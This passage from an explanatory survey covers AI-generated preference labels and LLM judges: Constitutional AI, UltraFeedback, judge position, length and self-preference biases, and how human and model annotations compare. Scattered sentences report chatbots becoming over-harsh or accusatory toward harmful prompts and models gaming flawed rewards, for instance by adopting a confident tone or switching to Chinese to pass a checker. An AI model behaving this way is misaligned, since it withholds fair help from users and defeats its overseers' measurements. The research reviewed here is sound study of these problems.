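For the choices in step 5, soft labels worked much better than hard ones. Reasoning helped larger models identify the better reply but pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and the trained chatbot's replies became more extreme. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. With this limit, a choice made with 99% confidence trains the reward model to score the preferred reply 0.4 higher than the other, instead of 4.6 higher.

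Chatbots trained for too long still became over-optimised, responding too harshly to harmful prompts or adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### UltraFeedback

Constitutional AI used model labels only for harmlessness. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) extended model annotation to general requests and published the data. They collected 63,967 prompts and, for each one, replies from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then scored every reply from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

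GPT-4 received a written description of each score and saw all four replies together, so that it would apply the same standard to each. It also had to justify every score. In a separate request, the researchers told it to act as a tutor and suggest improvements to each reply without supplying the answer. This produced 255,864 written critiques.

The pool included large and small models from the same families. Models in a family tend to write alike, so good and bad replies in the data would share a style, and a reward model trained on them would be less likely to associate style with quality.

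The researchers also compared reward models trained on the four separate scores with ones trained on a single overall score. Accuracy was nearly the same on three sets of human preferences, but on a fourth, which compares answers to factual questions, it was 65.2% with separate scores and 62.0% with overall scores. Using separate scores may not explain this difference, because GPT-4 gave the overall scores one reply at a time.

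### Choosing which pairs to annotate

UltraFeedback annotates four randomly chosen replies per prompt, even if they differ little. ActiveUltraFeedback has 30 models reply, then selects two of the replies for annotation. A group of small reward models estimates a range for each reply's score. One selection method, DeltaUCB, picks the pair whose scores could be furthest apart. If one reply's range is 1.5 to 2.5 and another's is −2 to 0, the gap could be as large as 4.5. The Qwen judge scores both replies, and the reward models train on the result, which improves their estimates for the next batch of prompts.

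The table compares ways of choosing pairs. The last two columns show how many points a chatbot trained with DPO gained on average across four benchmarks, and how many a reward model gained on RewardBench 2.

| Pair chosen | Replies annotated per prompt | Average scores of the pair | Chatbot's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.5 and 3.6 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Two replies likely to be strong | 2 | 4.9 and 4.7 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
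| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 4.9 and 1.6 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Largest possible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 4.7 and 2.1 | 12.0 | **33.9** |
| A large Qwen model's reply over a tiny one's | 0 | 4.5 and 2.9 | **13.7** | 10.0 |

Pairs of strong replies improved the chatbot least, probably because the judge can barely tell such replies apart. The method in the last row needs no judge, since it assumes that the larger model's reply is better. The resulting labels were good enough to train a chatbot with DPO but produced a poor reward model, perhaps because the replies always came from the same two models.

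AlpacaEval accounts for much of the chatbots' gains. Without it, DeltaUCB's average gain is 6.7 points and random selection's is 3.6. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DeltaUCB or a similar method produced a better chatbot than training on 60,000 random pairs. These methods reduce annotation but not computing, because 30 models still have to answer every prompt.

A developer can also choose which kind of annotation to request. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, based this choice on how uncertain the chatbot was. They measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is higher when the chatbot gives lower probabilities to the tokens of its own answer. They sorted 30,000 prompts by perplexity, divided them into three equal groups, and had GPT-3.5 annotate them:

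- For the least uncertain group, it wrote a critique, and the chatbot, Vicuna-7B, revised its own answer.
- For the middle group, it rewrote the answer itself.
- For the most uncertain group, it chose between two of Vicuna's answers.

The researchers turned every annotation into a preference pair, so the critiques' text never entered the training data. They justify the assignment by estimating how much the chatbot would learn from each kind of pair. Their examples also suggest an intuitive reason for it. Vicuna could fix its easier answers when given advice, but harder ones needed a stronger model. On the hardest prompts, Vicuna's two attempts differed enough that choosing between them was informative.

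After DPO, the resulting chatbot scored an average of 1.01 on a public reward model, compared with 0.80 for a chatbot trained only on choices, 0.72 for one with randomly assigned annotations, and 0.67 for one with the assignment reversed. These scores are less convincing because the same reward model had helped to determine the assignment. But six researchers also compared replies to 300 prompts without the reward model, and they preferred the mixed method's replies in 51% of cases and the choices-only replies in 19%.

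### Position and length

All these designs depend on judges whose errors follow patterns. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of human-judged comparisons, showing each pair of replies in both orders. If position had no effect, the first reply shown would win half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was within 0.2 percentage points of half, GPT-5.4's was 8.3 points away, and the small Qwen 3 8B's was 19.2 points away.

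Qwen 3 8B also gave almost exactly the same verdicts when asked again. Repeating a comparison exposes a person who clicks at random, but to detect a model that reliably favours one position, the developer has to swap the order of the replies.

The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4.1 points from an even split on MT-Bench. When it compared summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), its answers in the two orders conflicted on 908 pairs. In 794 of these, it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in only one did it choose whichever came first both times.

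Averaging the two orders removes a constant preference for one position, but it can't recover a judgement that the judge never made. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that swapping the replies reversed 55.4% of verdicts from four older open models. Random indecision can't explain this figure, because a judge that picks reply A with probability *p* in either order contradicts itself 2*p*(1 − *p*) of the time, which is never more than half. The researchers counted each reversed pair as a tie, which discarded any real preference on those pairs.

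Most of these losses may be tolerable. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had models compare school texts that teachers had already ranked. GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict regardless of which text came first for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the teachers' ranking, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. Across six judges and two sets of texts, consistency on distant pairs predicted how well a judge reproduced the human ranking, while consistency on close pairs hardly did. This favours methods like DeltaUCB, which look for pairs with a large gap.

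Evidence on whether model judges favour longer replies is contradictory. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most 0.01) between the difference in two replies' lengths and any judge's verdicts. This is surprisingly low, because longer replies often contain more useful material, so even an unbiased judge should favour them a little. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models rank eight answers to each of 620 questions from doctors. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average.

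Some of that advantage may be deserved, since a longer medical answer can cover more. But the researchers cite an experiment in which judges gave long answers high scores even when the answers were paired with unrelated questions.

A developer can estimate the effect of length and subtract it. In this example, that would move an answer down 1.31 places each time its length doubled. The correction would penalise padding and necessary detail equally, as similar corrections to reward models did. Adding training pairs in which the longer reply is worse, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, is more selective but removes only part of the bias.

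### A judge's own style and its relatives

A model that ranks its own answer first may be biased, or its answer may really be the best. Ansari and colleagues separated these possibilities by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

Self-preference is how many places higher a model ranks its own answer than the other judges do. It averaged 1.22 places across all eight models and was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but the other judges also put it first overall, and its self-preference was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.5 showed a self-preference of 0.73 places even though it ranked its own answer above just 30% of its competitors.

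The models showed self-preference even though the researchers had hidden the models' names. Revealing the names reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places, and removing the scoring criteria left it at 1.26 places. The models therefore seem to favour something in the text itself, such as its style or the kind of evidence it gives.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) support this explanation in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had models judge selections instead of generated text, which left little room for style, and self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. But judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true, so hiding authorship is still worthwhile.

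Using a different model as the judge avoids self-preference, but not a preference for related models. Awuni and colleagues used one judge from each of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, and no judge saw its own replies. Replies received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in their own family than from the other three judges.

Judges may favor replies from their own model family partly because the text is more familiar. They gave the tokens in those replies about twice the probability they gave tokens in other models' replies, and controlling for this difference statistically shrank the family effect by 61%. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that some self-preference remained even among the texts most predictable to each judge.

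Using a panel with one judge from each model family reduces the effect of judges favoring their own family. Gemma's replies gained 8.4 points from the judge in their family and Llama's gained 3.4, so averaging over four judges reduces the difference between them from 5 points to 1.25. A model from a family not represented on the panel would still be at a disadvantage.

A judge's preference for its own model family matters when a dataset draws replies from many models. UltraFeedback's pool included GPT-4, which was also its annotator, and ActiveUltraFeedback's pool included Qwen models, which a Qwen model judged. When all the replies come from one chatbot, this preference can't favour one model over another. The judge may still favour the reply closest to its own style, and training would then push the chatbot towards that style.

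### Why consistent errors do more harm

Suppose an annotator mislabels 20% of replies at random. A good reply then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a bad one 0.2, so training still favours good replies, and with enough data the errors average out. A majority vote of three such annotators would be wrong about 10% of the time.

Now suppose half the replies are bad and the annotator's only mistake is to approve bad replies that sound confident. If 40% of the bad replies sound confident, the overall error rate is again 20%. But a confident tone raises a bad reply's reward from 0 to 1, so training teaches the chatbot that tone. Once every reply sounds confident, the annotator approves all the bad ones. If half the replies are still bad, its error rate is then 50%. Adding two more annotators with the same bias would not reduce these errors.

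Most experiments on how an annotator's errors affect training use programs that check answers in mathematics and code. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that consistent errors can slow training, stop its progress or make it collapse, depending on which replies they affect. The worst of these outcomes happens only if the chatbot can exploit the errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a case in which faulty tests approved some wrong programs, but the model didn't learn to write more of them in 800 training steps. Its reward was too high, but its accuracy on new problems didn't change. In another case, a checker rejected answers in English, so the model learned to answer in Chinese.

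A chatbot can easily exploit a model annotator's biases about length and style, because it can change both in any reply. It can't exploit position bias this way, because it doesn't control where its reply appears. Position bias acts much like random error when the order of replies is random, but it becomes a consistent error if the developer always shows the newer model's reply second.

### What people still decide

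People choose the principles. Bai and colleagues chose theirs ad hoc, by their own account, and said that a wider group should develop such principles in future. When their chatbot became too accusatory, they rewrote some of the principles to discourage this, and its behaviour seemed to improve. They didn't have to relabel any data by hand, though someone still had to read the chatbot's replies and judge them too harsh.

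People also write the prompt and its examples. Bai and colleagues' models sometimes wrote a revision when asked for a critique, so the researchers added worked examples of each. Cui and colleagues had to define the difference between a 3 and a 4 for honesty. A mistake in a definition like this affects every annotation, whereas a careless human annotator affects only the annotations they write themselves.

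Human judgement also enters through the training of the model that annotates. When Bai and colleagues wanted the feedback model to reason before giving feedback, they used a chatbot that had been trained to be helpful using human comparisons, because it reasoned better than a model that had only been pretrained.

Finally, people have to check the results. Norman and colleagues recommend that developers test a judge with the replies in both orders, repeat each test at least three times, correct agreement for chance and use at least two different benchmarks. *DIAL* (2026) corrects several judges for order, then calibrates them with a limited number of human comparisons. Without human judgements, even a large study can show only how models differ. Ansari and colleagues collected 13,760 model judgements, but their physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study cannot show which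 judge's ranking a doctor would accept.

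## Human and model annotators compared

A developer thinking of replacing human annotators with a model can ask whether the model's labels match people's, whether a chatbot trained on the model's labels is as good as one trained on people's, and whether the model judges correctly where people make mistakes. Researchers often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all of them.

Agreement between human and model annotators alone shows little about who is right. Suppose people mark factual claims as true or false and get 80% of them right. A model that is always right would match them on only 80% of claims, while a model that had learned all their mistakes would match them on 100%.

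Agreement between annotators doesn't show how well their labels will work in training, because a chatbot can learn to exploit even rare errors if they are consistent. Good ratings for the chatbot don't prove that its annotator was right either, because the people who evaluate it may share the annotator's mistakes. If both wrongly believe that ice is good for a burn, the evaluators will prefer a chatbot that recommends ice.

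### How closely models match people

A model's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with one another. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, as they would if they split 84 to 16 on every comparison. With that split, a model that always picked the majority's reply would match a randomly chosen contractor 84% of the time, the highest rate any annotator could reach. A model at 75% would already match the contractors more often than they matched each other. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people agreed with one another on 62.7% of comparisons and with GPT-3.5 on 60.5%, so the model was close to the human level even though 60.5% looks low by itself.

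A model's low agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B predicted which reply people had preferred in 695 pairs with 53% and 55% accuracy, barely better than chance. The models may have judged badly, or the choices may have depended on personal taste that another person couldn't have predicted either. Mouse movements predicted the choices much better, but they reveal only the preferences of the person moving the mouse, so they don't show whether anyone else shares them.

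*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for comparing a model with human annotators. The test leaves out one person at a time and counts how often the model matches the remaining people at least as well as the left-out person does. It also counts how often the left-out person matches them at least as well as the model does, and subtracts an allowance from this second count because people cost more than models. The model passes if its count is significantly higher than the reduced count for at least half the people. The test needs three or more annotators and 50 to 100 items. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed.

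The same people have to label every item for this test, which rarely happens in large preference datasets. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. They draw three human annotations of each item and measure their agreement, R_h, with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa. They then replace one of the three annotations with the model's and measure again, which gives R_m. The model passes if

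R_m + 0.1 (1 − R_h) > R_h

in at least 95% of random resamples of the items. The second term allows a small loss of agreement in exchange for the lower cost.

Replacing one of three human annotators with a model changes two of the three pairs. If *a* is the model's agreement with one person, the group's agreement changes from R_h to an R_m of roughly (R_h + 2*a*)/3. On MultiPref, a dataset of choices between chatbot replies, R_h was 0.28. Gemini 3.1 Pro's R_m was 0.33, which makes *a* about 0.36, so Gemini apparently agreed with a typical person more than another person did. GPT-5.6 Terra's R_m was 0.24, which makes *a* about 0.22. On a dataset about persuasion, R_h was 0.31 and Gemini's R_m was only 0.06, so its agreement with people was slightly worse than chance.

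Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with the default prompt, and in 95 when each model used the best of up to five prompting methods. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because a model with several attempts has more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one method, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. The task mattered more than the model, as every model passed on one particular dataset and none passed on those about persuasion, hate speech and loneliness.

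The test becomes too easy to pass when human agreement is low. An annotator who answered at random would cut agreement to about a third of R_h, and the allowance exceeds this loss when R_h is below 0.13. In simulations, random annotators began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and the researchers advise against using the test when it is below 0.2. Many preference datasets for generated images, video and speech have agreement below that level.

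One dataset of images came with known right answers, so the researchers could compare the test's results with accuracy. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But the test can't detect mistakes that the model and the human annotators share. Annotators who secretly use AI can also distort the results, since their labels make people and models look more alike than they are.

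### Chatbots trained on each kind of label

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of chatbots trained with human labels and with model labels. They took public datasets of reply pairs that people had labelled and had Google's large PaLM 2 model label them again. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2's labels, and used each to train a small PaLM 2 chatbot.

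For summaries, human evaluators preferred the chatbot trained on model labels to the starting model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When evaluators compared the two trained chatbots directly, the one trained on model labels won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on dialogue. Evaluators found 88% of the replies from the chatbot trained on model labels harmless, compared with 76% for the one trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model.

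The human labels for dialogue came from the early Anthropic data, whose crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers only 63% of the time. PaLM 2 therefore matched quick crowdwork, a lower standard than careful expert labelling. Combining human and model labels worked no better than using human labels alone.

In the same year, Dubois, Li and colleagues built *AlpacaFarm*, in which models simulated human annotators at about a fiftieth of the price. Training methods that did well with the simulated labels also did well with human ones. That made the simulation useful for choosing a method, but it doesn't show that both kinds of labels produce equally good chatbots.

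Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, found a larger difference. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on each of two public datasets, HH-RLHF (the Anthropic dialogues) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared the trained models' replies to about 4,000 prompts with replies from the same model before DPO.

| Source of the labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
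|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| People, original labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| People, after a reward model's corrections | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for 6–7% of pairs chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for 6–7% of pairs chosen by the method | **58.1%** | **62.3%** |

On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels did not improve the chatbot, even though they led to about 75% accuracy in predicting the corrected human labels.

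The paper mainly compares GPT-4o's labels with corrected human labels (49.2% against 55.7%). To correct the labels, the researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those it disagreed with, which made up 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. GPT-4o's labels were only 1.8 points behind the original human labels on one dataset and 0.2 points behind on the other. Chance typically moves such differences by about 1 point, so most of the human labels' apparent advantage came from the reward model's corrections.

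The last row has a similar problem. The researchers took the answers for those 6–7% of pairs from the corrected data instead of collecting new ones, and they could produce that data only because people had already labelled everything. A developer who asked people about only 6% of the pairs would get uncorrected answers, though with so few pairs the developer could pay for more careful ones. The same number of randomly chosen labels helped much less, so the experiment is good evidence that it matters which pairs people label, but weaker evidence that 6% of the human effort can replace all of it.

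### Who is right when they disagree

To find out whether people or models label replies correctly more often, researchers need labels more reliable than those either usually produces. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had fewer than 20 trained annotators produce such labels under a strict protocol. The annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a model run any code. They could consult other models but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers then had the same pairs of replies annotated in other ways and counted how often the results matched these labels.

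| Annotator | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt | **93%** | **84%** |

People beat the models by 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones. Models combined with human curation beat people alone by 6 points on objective pairs but only 1 on subjective ones, probably because a model can check facts for annotators but can't help them judge which tone a user would prefer. However, people using AI tools produced the verified labels, so the comparison favours similar methods.

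Tools also made human labels more useful for training. The researchers started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on several benchmarks. Adding data that people had checked using only the prompt and two replies raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had guidelines written for each pair, and 3.2 points with the full protocol. In a related experiment, data that only models had checked added 0.1 points. An annotator's access to a search engine and a code interpreter may therefore matter as much as whether the annotator is a person.

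These results are partly out of date, since many of the labels came from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and the researchers couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models at scale. They also compared the combined vote of all their model annotators on standard benchmarks with their best reward model, which was trained on human-guided labels. The combined vote scored higher on two benchmarks with checkable answers (89.6 against 87.2 and 87.8 against 83.4), but the reward model was better at predicting which replies real users had preferred (79.8 against 75.7).

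### Critiques by people and by models

A critique can miss a real flaw or invent one, and people and models differ on both. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who did not.

By 2024, OpenAI had a code-reviewing model called CriticGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues reported that evaluators preferred model-written critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases where the code contained a naturally occurring error. The models caught more bugs than the reviewers but sometimes described bugs that didn't exist. A person working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer.

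Invented flaws may be worth tolerating, depending on how the critique is used. Suppose 50 of 100 replies contain one real flaw each, and annotators perform as in the table. The figures are made up but follow the pattern of the CriticGPT results.

| Critic | Real flaws found | Flaws invented | Net benefit if an invented flaw does as much harm as a real one does good | Net benefit if it does three times as much harm |
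|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 25 | 2 | 23 | 19 |
| Model | 40 | 15 | 25 | −5 |
| Model, with a person checking each claim | 36 | 3 | **33** | **27** |

A developer can use the model alone for programming, where tests reject faulty refinements, but not for first-aid advice. Checking a specific claim is usually faster than searching a reply for flaws, so the method in the last row is a good use of a person's time.

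The evidence on newer models is less complete. Wang and colleagues' 2026 study of correct verdicts with flawed critiques used human critiques as the standard, so it did not measure how many flaws the human annotators missed or invented.

Models can easily write long critiques, but the results from HelpSteer3 and *Seq@K* showed that these aren't necessarily specific. A person who wanted something particular from the reply already has a standard to judge it by, whereas a model needs to get one from a rubric, a test or an example, and tends to give general advice without it.

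### The price of labels and critiques

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Liu and colleagues put the cost of each human-labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70, for 10 seconds to 5 minutes of work, although some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay. They suggest budgeting $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for a label from a model shown similar human-labelled pairs, and $0.01 for automatic filtering. In their example, $50,000 buys 50,000 human labels and 500,000 model labels. The example also includes several million filtered pairs, which the budget doesn't cover because the labels use all of it.

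The difference in price between human and model annotators is larger for critiques than for labels. A person needs much longer to write a critique than to choose a reply, and Chen and colleagues' annotators earned $23 for each critique and code repair. A model that reasons before choosing has already written most of a critique, so requesting one adds little to the price of the label.

A cheap annotator can be the better buy even if it is much less accurate. At the prices above, $1,000 buys 2,000 human labels or 20,000 model labels for subjective pairs. The Skywork figures imply error rates of 24% for people without AI tools and 37% for models. If the errors are random and either reply in a pair is equally likely to be better, a human label carries 0.20 bits of information and a model label 0.05 bits. The $1,000 therefore buys about 410 bits from people or 990 bits from models.

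Errors that all point the same way change the result. Suppose the developer wants to know how often people prefer a blunt reply to a gentle one when a user is worried about their health. If the true share is near half, the average squared error of an estimate from *n* human labels is about 0.25/*n*. With thousands of labels, the model has almost no random error left, but its estimate is still off by a fixed amount *b*. Human labels give the better estimate once

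n > 0.25 / b²

If the model is off by 10 percentage points, 25 human labels are enough to beat it. If it is off by 5 points, 100 labels are needed, and if it is off by 1 point, 2,500. Beating a model that is off by 5 points costs $50 at $0.50 per label, or $2,500 with a specialist who charges $25 per label.

Developers have to settle thousands of questions like this one to build a fine-tuning dataset. Collecting 100 human labels for each of 1,000 questions would cost $50,000 at crowdwork prices, so a developer with $1,000 is often better off using a model, while one with a large budget is better off using people. Lambert similarly advises trying model feedback first and expecting to add human feedback as a project grows.

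The developer can also use a few human labels to correct many model labels:

corrected share = model's share on all pairs + (people's share − model's share on the pairs both judged)

Suppose the model picks the blunt reply in 60% of 20,000 pairs. On 200 pairs that people also judged, the model picks it in 58% and people in 45%, a difference of 13 points, so the corrected share is 60 − 13 = 47%. If the model and the people disagree on 20% of the shared pairs, this estimate has a typical error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 points for the 200 human labels alone. If they disagree on 37%, the typical error rises to 4.2 points, and the developer would do better to use only the human labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes more complex ways to combine many biased model labels with a few human ones, some with mathematical guarantees of recovering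 people's preferences.

### Choosing which pairs people see

Human labels are most useful on pairs that the model probably got wrong. Xu and colleagues look for these pairs as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels.
2. For each pair, they calculate the reward model's score for GPT-4o's choice minus its score for the other reply.
3. If the difference is large and positive, they keep the label. If it is strongly negative, they reverse the label without asking anyone.
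4. People label the pairs just above the cutoff for reversal.
5. The researchers train a new reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy model labels, and repeat the process. Each human label counts four times, so that the far more numerous model labels don't drown it out.

The last step was essential. In one experiment on HH-RLHF, five rounds raised the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without the extra weight and the strict selection of model labels, the same number of human labels raised it only to 75.8%.

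The method looks for labels that don't fit the general pattern, so it is likely to miss errors that are part of the pattern. Suppose GPT-4o prefers whichever reply sounds more confident. The reward model learns this preference and gives the confident replies high scores, so these pairs look like the safest in the dataset. Xu and colleagues have people check only a small sample of the apparently safe pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. A developer who suspects a consistent bias should check a larger random sample of them.

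Liu and colleagues use the reward model's performance on human-verified pairs to choose more pairs for models to label. For each verified pair that the reward model gets wrong, they retrieve up to eight similar pairs. For each one it gets right, they retrieve up to 8(1 − *p*), rounded up, where *p* is the probability it gives the verified choice, so a *p* of 0.9 leads to one new pair. The models see similar human-verified pairs as examples, so each human label influences many others. In a test over eight rounds, the reward model scored 83.0 with this human guidance and 74.5 with models alone.

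### Tasks for models and tasks for people

The case for model annotators is strongest where a program or a reliable source can verify the answer. Liu and colleagues found that models were faster and more reliable than their own human annotators in mathematics and programming, because few annotators are experts in every branch of either field. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with known answers, OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, identified the better reply in all the programming pairs and 87.5% of the mathematics pairs, but in only 67.5% of the pairs that tested knowledge. Human and model annotators both need a search tool to settle disputes about facts.

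Expert time is better spent writing rubrics, which apply to many replies, than labelling replies one at a time. Experts still have to label some replies themselves, because a developer can't otherwise know how inaccurate the model's labels are. In some companies, they are also the only people allowed to see the data.

On questions of value, a model can follow every written principle and still not weigh them as people would. Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of replies from two safety datasets by each of 21 principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. In HH-RLHF, one of the two, human annotators had chosen against the principles in 28.9% of the pairs where at least one principle favoured a reply and none opposed it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% and GPT-4o in 0.65%, though GPT-4o's figure means little because GPT-4o had also made the judgments by principle.

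This could be an argument for using model annotators when the goal is to apply written rules consistently. But some of the people who went against the principles may have cared about something the list left out or GPT-4o misread. A developer who wants to know what people value would lose that information by switching to a model. The researchers also found that models ranked the principles differently from people when the principles conflicted. A company can choose to use its own ranking, but it shouldn't then describe the labels as human preferences.

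People with different experiences may also disagree about what is harmful, and a model can match the average judgement without matching that of some groups. Omar and colleagues examined this with DICES-350, a dataset in which people of different ages, education levels, genders and races judged the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed the test when the researchers drew annotators from the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed within each of 13 groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and both GPT-5.6 models failed among Latinx annotators. A developer who tested only against the whole pool could have replaced these annotators with a model that didn't reliably reflect their judgement.
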